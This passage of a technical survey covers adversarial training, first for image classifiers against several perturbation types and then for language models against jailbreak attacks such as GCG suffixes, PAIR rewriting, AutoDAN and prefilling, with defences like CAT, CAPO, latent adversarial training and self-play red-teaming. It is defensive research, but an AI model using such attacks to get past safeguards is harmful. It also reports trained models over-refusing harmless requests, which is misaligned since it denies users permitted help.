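Unrolling uses this objective, which turns the game into an ordinary minimisation problem. Small enough descent steps lower $h$ every time, so training cannot cycle. If $h$ is smooth, gradient descent finds an ε-stationary point in a number of steps proportional to $\varepsilon^{-2}$.

The defender has to differentiate through the attack, and this can change the outcome. In the game $f(u,v)=-u^2+5uv-v^2$, suppose the attacker starts at 0 and takes one step of size 0.05. The attack is then $v=0.25u$, a tenth of the way to the best reply. As shown earlier, a defender who holds the attack fixed moves away from the minimax point at zero, because the attack covers less than 16% of the distance from 0 to the best reply. If the defender differentiates through the attack, the objective is $h(u)=0.1875u^2$ and descent moves $u$ towards zero.

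The attack still has to cover at least about 8% of the distance to the best reply. Below that, $h$ curves downward and the defender moves away from zero even with the exact gradient.

A longer attack also makes training harder because, in the worst case, each attack step can multiply the effect of a change in the weights by $1+\sigma L$, where σ is the attacker's step size. With $\sigma L=0.5$, ten steps can multiply the effect by 58 and twenty steps by 3,300, so the defender may need much smaller steps. The sign function in standard PGD is not smooth either, so the guarantee applies better to plain gradient steps than to the usual max-norm attack.

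The guarantee also covers only the attacker in the formula. Hamm and Mehra's defence against FGSM failed against an attack network. A proof that training had reached a stationary point for the FGSM attacker would not have prevented that failure. This approach is therefore most useful with a strong attack algorithm, and a developer still has to test the classifier against other attacks.

### Worst-case hardness and everyday training

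Hardness results describe the worst game in a class, not how often such games occur. Finding the global minimum of a nonconvex function is also intractable in general, yet gradient descent trains deep networks well. But minimax training lacks even the guarantee, which ordinary training has, of reaching a stationary point in a reasonable number of steps.

Bernasconi and Castiglioni suggest that their hardness result explains much of the trouble people have had training GANs and robust classifiers. It may, but their proof cannot establish this, because their hard games encode circuits and nobody has shown that the loss of an image classifier contains anything similar. Most of Berard and colleagues' GANs settled at or near stable points, so at least some large games seem to be easier than the worst case.

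PGD training rarely cycles, and its main weakness is that its search for perturbations can miss damaging attacks. No efficient algorithm can rule this out for every network, because finding the worst perturbation is a nonconcave problem.

The results rule out a solver that is efficient for every smooth game, which would have been the most ambitious answer to Hamm and Mehra's request for minimax algorithms that handle general attacks. A faster method has to exploit some property of the network or the attack class, and the PŁ condition is the most plausible candidate so far for attack networks. Current practice suggests that the condition often fails for attacks on individual images. If it held and there were no hard budget, a long enough gradient search would find the maximum loss from any starting point, so one start would be enough, but Wong and colleagues ran their test attack from ten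 random starts per image.

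## Training against several kinds of attack at once

So far the attacker has had a single perturbation budget, usually a limit on the change to any one pixel value. A real attacker may prefer to change a few pixels a lot, or to rotate the picture. Hamm and Mehra proposed training against the strongest of several attacks, but this took too much computation for them to carry out. Later researchers reduced the computation enough to train against a few attack types, but the resulting classifiers remain weak against attacks left out of training.

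### Robust in one norm, vulnerable in another

Most of this work adds the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ norms to the $\ell_\infty$ norm used so far. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the usual limits are 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$, 0.5 for $\ell_2$ and 12 for $\ell_1$. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can shift all 3,072 values by 0.031 each, for a total change of about 96. An $\ell_1$ attacker is limited to a total change of 12, but can change 12 values all the way from 0 to 1.

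Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models*, trained an 18-layer network against each norm separately. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. Union accuracy counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under all three attacks.

| Trained against | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
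| $\ell_2$ | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| $\ell_1$ | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |

Standard $\ell_\infty$ training therefore gave almost no protection against an $\ell_1$ attacker. *Auto-ART* (2026) found the same weakness in ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. On average, their accuracy was 23.5 percentage points lower under the worst of several norms than under $\ell_\infty$ attacks alone.

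Attacks that aren't bounded by a norm cause similar failures. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) let the attacker rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels. Their CIFAR-10 classifier trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks was 71% accurate under those attacks, at a budget of 4/255, but about 9% accurate under rotations and shifts. A classifier trained against rotations and shifts was about 83% accurate under them and 0% accurate under $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

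Tramèr and Boneh also proved that the conflict is unavoidable for some data. Suppose the label $y$ is +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals $y$ most of the time. There are also 10,000 weak features, each with mean $0.02y$ and standard deviation 1. Their sum has mean $200y$ and standard deviation 100, so its sign equals $y$ about 98% of the time.

An $\ell_1$ attacker with a budget of 2 can change the sum of the weak features by only 2, but it can flip the strong feature, so a classifier that relies on the strong feature fails. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a budget of 0.04 cannot flip the strong feature, but it can move the mean of the sum to $-200y$, so a classifier that relies on the weak features fails. No classifier can beat random guessing on average over the two attacks. A similar result holds for $\ell_\infty$ attacks and rotations, because a rotation can move the strong feature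 away from the position the classifier relies on.

The trade-off is less extreme on real images. With separate CIFAR-10 classifiers, Tramèr and Boneh reached 71.0% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 66.2% under $\ell_1$ attacks, so a single classifier with no trade-off could have had a union accuracy of 66.2%. Their best single classifier reached 61.1%.

### The average and the maximum

Let $\ell_{ij}(u)$ be the highest loss that attack type $j$ can cause on image $i$ when the network has weights $u$. With $N$ images and $M$ attack types, Tramèr and Boneh's two training objectives are

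$$\text{average:}\;\; \min_u \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell_{ij}(u), \qquad \text{maximum:}\;\; \min_u \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{1\le j\le M}\ell_{ij}(u).$$

Average accuracy across attacks can hide a serious weakness. A classifier with 90% accuracy under one attack and 20% under another has a higher average than one with 50% under both, but an attacker who can choose will use the second attack and reduce the first classifier's accuracy to 20%.

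The maximum objective also differs from Hamm and Mehra's formula, in which the attacker must use one attack type on the whole dataset. Under the maximum objective, the attacker can choose an attack type for each image, which can do more damage, as in the earlier example with ten inputs.

Both objectives require a lot of computation. A ten-step attack in each of three norms takes 30 pairs of forward and backward passes per batch, and the weight update takes one more. The total of 31 is 2.8 times the 11 required for a single attack. On CIFAR-10, 100 epochs would take about 1.21 million pairs instead of 430,100. The average objective takes slightly more because the defender computes weight gradients on all three attacked versions of each image.

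Training only on the attack type that is currently worst for the dataset takes less computation, but it can oscillate. In the earlier example with two weights, the losses under attacks $a$ and $b$ are $1+2u_1+u_2$ and $1-2u_1+u_2$, and both start at 1. Suppose the defender uses a step size of 0.01 and takes 50 steps against $a$ before checking again which attack is worse. The loss under $a$ falls to −1.5, but the loss under $b$ rises to 2.5. Another 50 steps against $b$ bring both losses to 0. Training on the average of the two attacks also brings both losses to 0 after 100 steps, without either loss rising along the way. If the defender checks after every step, the worst loss never rises above 1.03, so the size of the oscillation depends on how many steps the defender takes between checks.

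### Searching several norms together

Maini, Wong and Kolter combined the three searches into one in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), works as follows for each image:

1. Start from a perturbation of zero and compute the gradient of the loss.
2. Take one trial step for each norm. The $\ell_\infty$ step changes every value by the same amount, the $\ell_2$ step follows the gradient, and the $\ell_1$ step changes only the values with the largest gradients.
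3. Project each trial perturbation onto its own norm's budget.
4. Keep the one that causes the highest loss, and repeat from there.

The three trial steps share one backward pass, but each needs its own forward pass. Croce and Hein measured 306 seconds per epoch for MSD, compared with 466 for the maximum over three separate searches and 151 for $\ell_\infty$ training alone.

On CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues reported a union accuracy of 47.0% for MSD, 40.6% for the average objective and 34.9% for the maximum. Surprisingly, the maximum did worst even though it is the objective closest to the test. When Croce and Hein retrained the same kind of network, the maximum reached 44.0% and MSD 43.9%, so the original gap probably came from the training settings. Maini and colleagues had also found the maximum hard to tune on MNIST, where only 10% of the settings they tried gave a union accuracy above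 40%, while about 40% of the settings for MSD gave more than 50%. MSD's main advantages are therefore that it needs less computation and, at least on MNIST, is easier to tune.

Training on several gradient attacks can also leave a network with weaknesses that those attacks miss. Tramèr and Boneh found that MNIST classifiers learned filters that output zero for any pixel below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an $\ell_\infty$ attacker cannot lift them above the threshold. An $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attacker can, but the gradient below the threshold is zero, so a gradient search doesn't find the attack. Attacks that use only the classifier's decisions cut the accuracy of these classifiers, which had looked much more robust under gradient attacks, to about half.

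### Weighting the attack types

MSD still tries every norm at every step, which becomes expensive with many attack types. Awasthi, Yu and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness Across Representation Spaces*, trained against six types using only one per batch. Three were the usual norms applied to pixels. The others applied the same norms to the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Their algorithm uses multiplicative weights, a standard method for repeated games:

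1. Give every attack type a score of 1.
2. For each batch, pick one type with probability proportional to its score, run that attack and update the network.
3. After five epochs, measure the loss $L_i$ under each type on images reserved for this purpose, and multiply that type's score by $e^{\eta L_i}$.
4. Repeat for 40 rounds, then average the weights of the networks from the last three rounds.

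Suppose two attack types start with equal scores and cause losses of 1.0 and 1.5. With η = 1, their probabilities in the next round are 38% and 62%. A greedy defender would train only on the attack with the higher loss and could lose protection against the other.

The guarantee applies to an idealised version of this algorithm. In each round $t$, the defender finds weights $u_t$ whose loss on the weighted mixture of attacks is within δ of the best possible. If all losses lie between 0 and $R$, and there are $k$ attack types, then after a number of rounds proportional to $R^2\log k/\varepsilon^2$,

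$$\max_i \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_i(u_t)\;\le\;\min_u\max_i L_i(u)+\varepsilon+\delta.$$

The proof first shows that the score updates keep the average loss under each attack type at most ε above the average loss on the weighted mixtures. It then uses the fact that the loss of $u_t$ on its own mixture is within δ of the best possible loss on that mixture, which is at most $\min_u\max_i L_i(u)$ because an average cannot exceed a maximum.

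With six attacks, $R$ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 180 rounds, up to a constant factor. Each round requires nearly optimal training, which nobody can ensure for a deep network. The guarantee applies to a random choice among all $T$ networks, but the practical version averages the weights of three. Because $L_i$ is an average over the dataset, the theorem does not bound the loss when an attacker chooses a different attack type for each image.

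On CIFAR-10, the practical version of multiplicative weights had a union accuracy of 36.2% over the six attacks, compared with 32.0% for training on the worst type in each round and 29.7% for cycling through the types in a fixed order. Most of the lead over worst-type training came from averaging the last three networks, which Awasthi and colleagues did not do for the other methods. Without averaging, multiplicative weights reached 33.2%, with a standard deviation of 6.0 points across runs. Its advantage was much clearer on MNIST, where its union accuracy without averaging was 35.3%, compared with 12.3% and 3.7% for the other two methods.

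Training against all six types took 9.5 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 7.7 hours for $\ell_\infty$ attacks on pixels alone. On MNIST, running gradient attacks from 20 random starts lowered the averaged network's union accuracy from 35.9% to 28.1%. The tests used only gradient attacks, so the true figures could be even lower.

### Training on the two extreme norms

Croce and Hein reduced the number of attacks by leaving out $\ell_2$. A linear classifier that withstands every $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ attack within budget also withstands every weighted average of such attacks, because averaging its inputs averages its outputs with the same weights. These averages include every perturbation whose $\ell_2$ norm is at most about $\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty}$, where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_\infty$ are the two budgets. For CIFAR-10 this is $\sqrt{12\times 8/255}\approx 0.61$,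 above the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5.

This is only a rule of thumb for deep networks, because they are not linear. Croce and Hein tested it by varying the two budgets while keeping their product constant. Robustness to $\ell_2$ attacks stayed about the same, as the rule predicts.

Extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT) starts from a network that is already robust in one norm. For each batch, the defender picks either the $\ell_1$ or the $\ell_\infty$ attack, with probability proportional to the network's recent error under that attack. A network with errors of 92% under $\ell_1$ and 52% under $\ell_\infty$ would train against $\ell_1$ on 64% of batches. Three epochs of this training are enough on CIFAR-10, and one is enough on ImageNet.

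In Croce and Hein's largest CIFAR-10 experiment, three epochs of training raised the union accuracy of a 70-layer network from 8.1% to 51.2% but lowered its accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks from 65.6% to 54.3%. On ImageNet, one epoch raised the union accuracy of a small vision transformer from 2.7% to 26.7%, with budgets of 4/255 for $\ell_\infty$, 2 for $\ell_2$ and 255 for $\ell_1$.

The table compares the methods using Croce and Hein's results from training the 18-layer network from scratch, but the times come from their fine-tuning runs on the same architecture.

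| Method | Clean accuracy | Union accuracy | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One norm at random per batch | 83.9% | 40.4% | 161 |
| Average over three norms | 84.6% | 40.1% | 479 |
| Maximum over three norms | 80.4% | 44.0% | 466 |
| MSD | 81.1% | 43.9% | 306 |
| E-AT | 81.9% | 42.4% | 160 |

E-AT's union accuracy was 1.6 points lower than with the maximum objective, but training took about a third of the time. The average objective has little advantage here, since picking one norm at random gave almost the same result with a third of the computation.

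E-AT does poorly when the $\ell_2$ budget is too large for the two extreme norms to cover. When Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, raised this budget from 0.5 to 1.5, well above the limit of 0.61, E-AT's union accuracy was 25.5%, compared with 35.6% for the maximum.

### Newer methods

RAMP, Jiang and Singh's method, also uses two norms, but chooses the pair with the largest sets of allowed perturbations. The defender attacks every image in both norms and trains on the more damaging version. For images the network still classifies correctly under the first attack, a penalty pulls its prediction under the second attack towards its prediction under the first. When training from scratch, the defender also runs an epoch of ordinary training from the same starting weights, and keeps the part of each layer's change that agrees with the change from adversarial training.

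With the larger $\ell_2$ budget, RAMP reached 37.1%. With the usual budgets, its union accuracy from scratch was 44.6%, compared with 44.0% for the maximum, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. Fine-tuning large networks gave bigger gains over E-AT. RAMP reached 53.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 51.6% for E-AT, and 29.1% on ImageNet, compared with 23.4%. However, Croce and Hein had reported 26.7% for E-AT with the same ImageNet architecture. They had also reported 21.7% for E-AT with a 50-layer network on ImageNet, above RAMP's 20.9%. Jiang and Singh used a larger set of attacks, which may explain part of the difference.

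Work from 2025 and 2026 has not produced a clear leader. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights to RAMP, and claims the best union accuracy on CIFAR-10 at two sets of budgets. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) uses several expert networks and a router that combines them differently for each image. Its union accuracy was 18.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.2% for MSD, and 39.7% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 35.8% for MSD. The RAMP experiments used different datasets, so these results cannot be used to rank the methods. In their work on the Muon optimiser, Yan and colleagues also combined $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks on ImageNet, but they trained for 100 epochs, whereas E-AT used one.

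Some published figures are also mislabelled. *Generalist++* (2025) lists a "union" accuracy of 60.7% for a classifier that scored 53.3% under $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 68.1% under $\ell_2$ attacks. The 60.7% is the average of those two scores, and union accuracy cannot exceed the lower one.

Union accuracy, even when computed correctly, assumes that the attacker uses only one type of attack per image. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker divide the budget, for example using half the allowed rotation and half the allowed pixel change. This lowered the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 classifier from 65.7% to 56.0% and of their MNIST classifier from 83.8% to 62.6%. Combining $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%, as expected from the argument about linear classifiers. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) argues that even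 this attacker is too weak, because a real one could use the full rotation and the full pixel change together.

### Choosing among several classifiers at random

If no single network can withstand every attack, the defender can train several and pick one at random for each input. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues proved in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) that for any deterministic classifier in their version of the game, some randomised one performs better. On CIFAR-10, they reported 55% accuracy for a randomised defence under a PGD attack adapted to it, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training. Meunier and colleagues proposed learning a finite mixture of classifiers.

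The advantage of choosing a network at random depends on how we measure the damage from an attack. If the loss is convex in the network's output, as cross-entropy is, averaging the outputs of several networks gives a worst-case loss no higher than choosing one of them at random. This can fail for classification error, as in the example from Meunier and colleagues where choosing at random lowered the error from 1 to 3/4.

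Under some conditions, a single network can also replace a mixture. *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (2020) shows this for games between two neural networks. In these games, an equilibrium exists if each player may use weighted averages of networks. Averages of relatively few networks come close to this equilibrium, and one larger network can compute such an average by running the smaller ones side by side. The theorem requires the payoff to be linear in each network's output when the other's is fixed. Robust training does not meet this condition because its loss is a nonlinear function of the classifier's output.

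#### The double oracle procedure

The double oracle procedure builds a mixture one network at a time. Each player keeps a pool of choices and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the error for every pairing of a classifier and an attack in the pools, and solve this small matrix game for the best mixed strategies.
2. Find the defender's best reply to the attacker's mixture, and the attacker's best reply to the defender's.
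3. Add both replies to the pools, and stop when neither improves on the current result.

In the earlier example with two classifiers, A has an error of 10% under attack 1 and 50% under attack 2, and B has the reverse. If the pools start with A and attack 1, the procedure runs as follows.

| Round | Defender's pool | Attacker's pool | Solution | Error | Best replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | A against 1 | 10% | Attacker adds 2 |
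| 2 | A | 1, 2 | A against 2 | 50% | Defender adds B |
| 3 | A, B | 1, 2 | Both players mix equally | 30% | No improvement |

The last row is the saddle point found earlier. Simple alternation never reaches it, but the double oracle does because it keeps the old choices. Hamm and Mehra's 80 rounds of retraining did not keep them.

If each player has finitely many choices and always finds the best reply, the procedure always ends at a saddle point. With deep networks, neither player can be sure of finding the best reply, and each of the defender's replies takes a complete training run. On CIFAR-10, ten rounds of ordinary training for 100 epochs would take 391,000 pairs of forward and backward passes, not counting attack searches, and the pools might still be growing after that.

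*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) solves a related game with a fixed set of $n$ classifiers. In each round, the attacker finds the best perturbation against the current mixture of classifiers, and multiplicative weights then shift the defender towards those that withstand it. Getting within $\delta$ of the equilibrium takes a number of rounds proportional to $\ln n/\delta^2$, which is about 160 for five classifiers and $\delta = 0.1$, ignoring the constant factor. Other solvers for mixed equilibria are harder to use here. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) notes that many of them assume unlimited choices, while a perturbation budget limits the attacker.

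#### Objections to randomised defences

One objection is that running several networks takes more computation. Averaging the outputs of ten networks takes ten forward passes per image. Choosing one of them at random takes one pass, the same as an ordinary classifier, although the defender must still train and store all ten. A defender who needs fast answers would therefore choose at random, even where averaging gives a better guarantee on the loss.

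A more serious objection is that the attacker can average over the randomness by looking for one perturbation that works against most of the networks. If the same perturbation fools all of them, mixing them doesn't help. The equilibrium calculation allows for this attacker, so the 30% error in the example still holds. But in practice the best attack on a mixture is hard to find.

Suppose one network fails when the attacker moves a point left by more than 0.5, and another fails when the attacker moves it right by more than 0.5. After a move of $\delta$ to the right, their safety margins are $0.5+\delta$ and $0.5-\delta$. The average is always 0.5, so its gradient is zero and an attack that follows it never moves the point, although a move of 0.6 either way would fool one of the networks. Perdomo and Singer show that attacks on the average can be arbitrarily ineffective. Finding the best attack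 is NP-hard in general, even for linear classifiers. Their exact method searches up to $k^n$ regions for $n$ linear classifiers and $k$ classes, which is 100,000 regions for five classifiers and ten classes. The 55% from Pinot and colleagues is therefore hard to interpret without tests against stronger attacks.

The equilibrium also depends on the attacker getting only one try. Suppose the defender draws a new classifier for each submission. An attacker who uses attack 1 and resubmits the same images until the defender draws B then raises the error in the example from 30% to at least 50%. The defender can limit the number of attempts through access control, but the mixture itself does not provide this protection.

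### Attacks left out of training

Researchers measure robustness to unforeseen attacks with test suites of attacks that the defender did not train on. Croce and Hein used eight for CIFAR-10. Three changed small parts of the image: a few pixels, a patch or a frame around the edge. The other five used fog, snow, striped noise, elastic distortion and JPEG compression. The attacker searched for the most damaging version of each, which makes the test harder than adding random fog or snow. An image counts towards union accuracy only if the classifier withstands all eight attacks.

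| Training | Clean accuracy | Average over eight attacks | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 81.9% | 30.5% | 2.0% |
| $\ell_1$ only | 83.5% | 34.9% | 8.6% |
| Perceptual distance | 82.6% | 33.9% | 8.0% |
| MSD | 81.0% | 38.7% | 12.9% |
| Maximum over three norms | 80.1% | 39.7% | 15.3% |
| E-AT | 79.1% | 40.4% | 15.9% |

Perceptual training replaces the norm with a learned measure of how different two images look, based on a neural network's internal activations. In principle, this covers many kinds of change at once. Perceptual training did better than $\ell_\infty$ training but only about half as well as E-AT on the union. The comparison is not exact, because the perceptually trained classifier had a different architecture from the others.

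Training on several norms clearly helped, but partly because some of the held-out attacks resemble the training attacks. An attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount is much like an $\ell_1$ attack, and E-AT's accuracy against it was 39.5%, compared with 7.3% after $\ell_\infty$ training. Fog is less like an attack in any of the three norms, and E-AT's accuracy under it was 34.8%, worse than the 47.3% of the classifier with no adversarial training.

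Training can also penalise variation in the network's predictions between attacks, as RAMP does for its two norms. On a suite of six unseen attacks, Jiang and Singh reported a union accuracy of 26.1% for RAMP, 24.4% for the maximum and 21.9% for E-AT. RAMP differs from the maximum in other ways, so the penalty may explain only part of this small gain. These accuracies are higher than Croce and Hein's partly because the suite excluded patch and frame attacks, and adding an attack can only lower union accuracy.

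None of these methods is robust enough to be called "general". The best classifier in each comparison failed on about three-quarters or more of the images when the attacker could choose from a handful of unfamiliar attacks. Developers can reasonably claim robustness to the norms and budgets they trained and tested against, and they should report results for each new attack type separately.

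## Training language models against adversarial prompts

An attacker can follow the loss gradient to alter an image because pixel values vary almost continuously. A prompt consists of tokens (words or parts of words), and the attacker can only add, remove or replace whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible 20-token suffixes to a request. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a standard method of searching for such suffixes, uses gradients to shortlist candidates but must run the model on each one. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) count 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes for one GCG attack, compared with 10 of each for ten steps of PGD, in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*.

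The attack class is also harder to define for text than for images. A perturbation budget makes sense for images because a small change leaves the picture looking the same. With text, an attacker can rephrase a request completely, put it inside a story or spread it over several messages and still be asking for the same thing. No agreed measure of distance covers all of these changes.

A third difficulty is that a language model can avoid every harmful reply by refusing every request, whereas an image classifier that gives every picture the same label has a high error. The defender's objective therefore has to reward helpfulness too. Xhonneux and colleagues tested a model trained with R2D2, an early method that trains against GCG suffixes, and found that it refused "Tell me a story". Its refusals depended more on the grammar of a request than on the content. Common tests of knowledge had not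 revealed this because they did not use the chat format in which the model had learned to refuse.

### Attacks on token embeddings

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Xhonneux and colleagues let the attacker change these numbers directly, which makes the search continuous again. Let $x$ be a harmful request, $E(x)$ its embeddings, $y$ a safe reply and $\hat y$ a harmful one. The model with weights $u$ gives a reply the probability $p_u$. The attacker looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful reply most likely, moving the embedding of each token $i$ by at most ε:

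$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon}\;\log p_u(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta).$$

The defender then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_u(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)+\log p_u(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_u(y'\mid x')\big],$$

where $x'$ is an ordinary request and $y'$ a helpful reply. The first two terms make the safe reply more likely under attack and the harmful one less likely. The last term preserves helpfulness.

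The algorithm, called CAT, takes ten gradient-sign steps to find $\delta^*$, then holds it fixed and updates the weights. The harmful reply's log-probability can fall without limit, so Xhonneux and colleagues shrink the gradient of each safety term once the term passes a cut-off. The attacker ignores the safe reply, so the game is not quite zero-sum and holding the attack fixed is an approximation, as it is when an image attacker maximises the margin.

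A second version, CAPO, needs no ordinary requests. It compares the model with its original version, $p_0$:

$$h=\log\frac{p_u(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p_0(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_u(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p_0(\hat y\mid x)},\qquad \text{loss}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

With β = 0.25, the target for $h$ is 2. The defender is then trained to make the odds of the safe reply over the harmful one under attack about 7.4 times the original model's odds without an attack. The loss rises if $h$ exceeds the target, which makes the model less likely to drift towards refusing every request.

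| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes per attack | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Weight updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Examples per update | 256 | 64 | 64 |
| Total passes | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Seconds per update | 1,568 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

At these speeds, CAT's updates would take about 42 minutes on one A100 graphics card and R2D2's about 36 days. R2D2 already reduces its average to about 324 passes per example by refreshing its attacks only every few updates.

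Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models with 2 to 7 billion weights and tested them on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. They attacked the models with GCG and two methods that produce readable prompts: PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request, and AutoDAN, which uses a genetic search. On Zephyr-7B, PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests after R2D2 training and 10% after CAT. On Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, PAIR still succeeded often after CAT. None of the three attacks succeeded against Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO, but with only 40 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%.

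Fine-tuning Gemma with CAPO's loss but no attacks did not improve robustness, so the perturbations were essential. A single attack step gave about the same robustness as ten but left the model slightly less useful. Larger budgets and smaller values of β made the model more robust and less useful.

### Why continuous attacks are an imperfect substitute

Suppose one token has the embedding (1, 0), the nearest other token is at (0, 1), and ε is 0.1. Replacing the first token with the second moves the embedding by 1.41, far more than ε allows. The attacker can move it to (1, 0.1), but no text produces that embedding. The attacker also cannot add a suffix, because a perturbation only changes existing tokens. In this example, the original prompt is the only possible prompt in the attack class.

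The perturbations can still be powerful. Moving each of 100 token embeddings by 0.1 gives a total Euclidean length of 1, the length of one embedding in this example. A model that keeps refusing under every such change may also resist many real prompts, because perturbations and prompts both have to alter what the later layers compute. But the defender may give up helpfulness to resist perturbations that nobody can type, while the training still doesn't cover a long role-play prompt.

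The evidence that robustness to continuous attacks carries over to token-level attacks is mostly empirical. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under continuous attacks and the loss under GCG. The reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that they had only four data points, all from versions of Gemma. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses a linear attention model with a trainable embedding matrix. Its inputs are vectors, so a small change to the input produces a small change to the embedding. Replacing a token in a real prompt is not a small change in this sense, so the theory supports the method only by analogy.

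Adding some real text attacks is a more direct remedy. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, a 2025 method that combines discrete and continuous attacks in about the same running time as CAT. It also cites evidence from Fu and colleagues that training on adversarial suffixes of length n protects against suffixes of length proportional to n². If the constant of proportionality were 1, training on 20-token suffixes would protect against 400-token ones. This would make searching for short suffixes much more useful, but only against suffix attacks.

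### Perturbing internal activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the attack deeper into the network. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, argue that later layers represent more abstract features, so perturbing them may reach the source of harmful behaviour more directly. Let $a_u(x)$ be the activations that the lower layers produce for a prompt. With the same two safety terms as before, the problem is

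$$\min_u\;\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log p_u(y\mid a_u(x)+\delta^*)+\log p_u(\hat y\mid a_u(x)+\delta^*)\Big].$$

In the experiments on harmful requests, the attacker minimises the defender's loss with the safe and harmful replies swapped. Swapping the replies reverses the sign of the loss above, so the game is zero-sum. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed the embeddings and four layers spread through the network, with a separate limit on the Euclidean norm of each perturbation. They perturbed only the prompt's activations, because the attacker and defender train on different replies. They preserved helpfulness by also training the model on ordinary conversations, or by penalising it for departing from the original model on those conversations.

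The table gives results for Llama-3-8B. Refusal training uses the same pairs of safe and harmful replies, but without perturbations. "Prefilling" means the attacker supplies the start of the model's reply. The figures for the attacks are success rates.

| Test | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
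| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Knowledge test (MMLU) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

Refusal training alone accounted for most of the improvement on three of the four attacks, but it made PAIR more successful. Adding the perturbations took nine times as many passes as refusal training, and so did attacking only the embeddings, since one backward pass supplies the gradients for every layer. On Llama-2-7B, R2D2 needed over 700 times as many passes as LAT but only about 36 times as many GPU-hours, so pass counts exaggerate LAT's practical saving.

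The defender's update also takes computation. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) suggests representation fine-tuning, which learns small, low-rank changes to the activations instead of retraining all the weights.

The 99.8% figure for harmless requests is doubtful. Sheshadri and colleagues wrote their own test set and counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. Results are worse on XSTest, which consists of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Linux process. One later study found that a released LAT model answered 62% of these questions. Another reported 55.2% for a version of Qwen2.5-7B and only 0.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. The 0.4% figure may be due to poor settings or a scoring problem, because the same model answered 82.4% of another set of harmless prompts that resembled attacks. Even so, LAT appears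 to reduce helpfulness more than the original tests suggested.

### One model in both roles

Both of those later studies train an attacker that writes real text, using a language model to rewrite harmful requests so that they get past the defender. The attacker keeps its weights between updates, so training is again a game between two learners.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use a single model for both roles. Their method, Self-RedTeam, works as follows:

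1. The model, acting as attacker, receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it. Half of the training requests skip this step.
2. The same model, acting as defender, replies. Each role reasons privately before answering.
3. A separate classifier judges whether the prompt and reply are harmful and whether the reply is a refusal.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the shared weights for both roles at once, making outputs with above-average rewards more likely.

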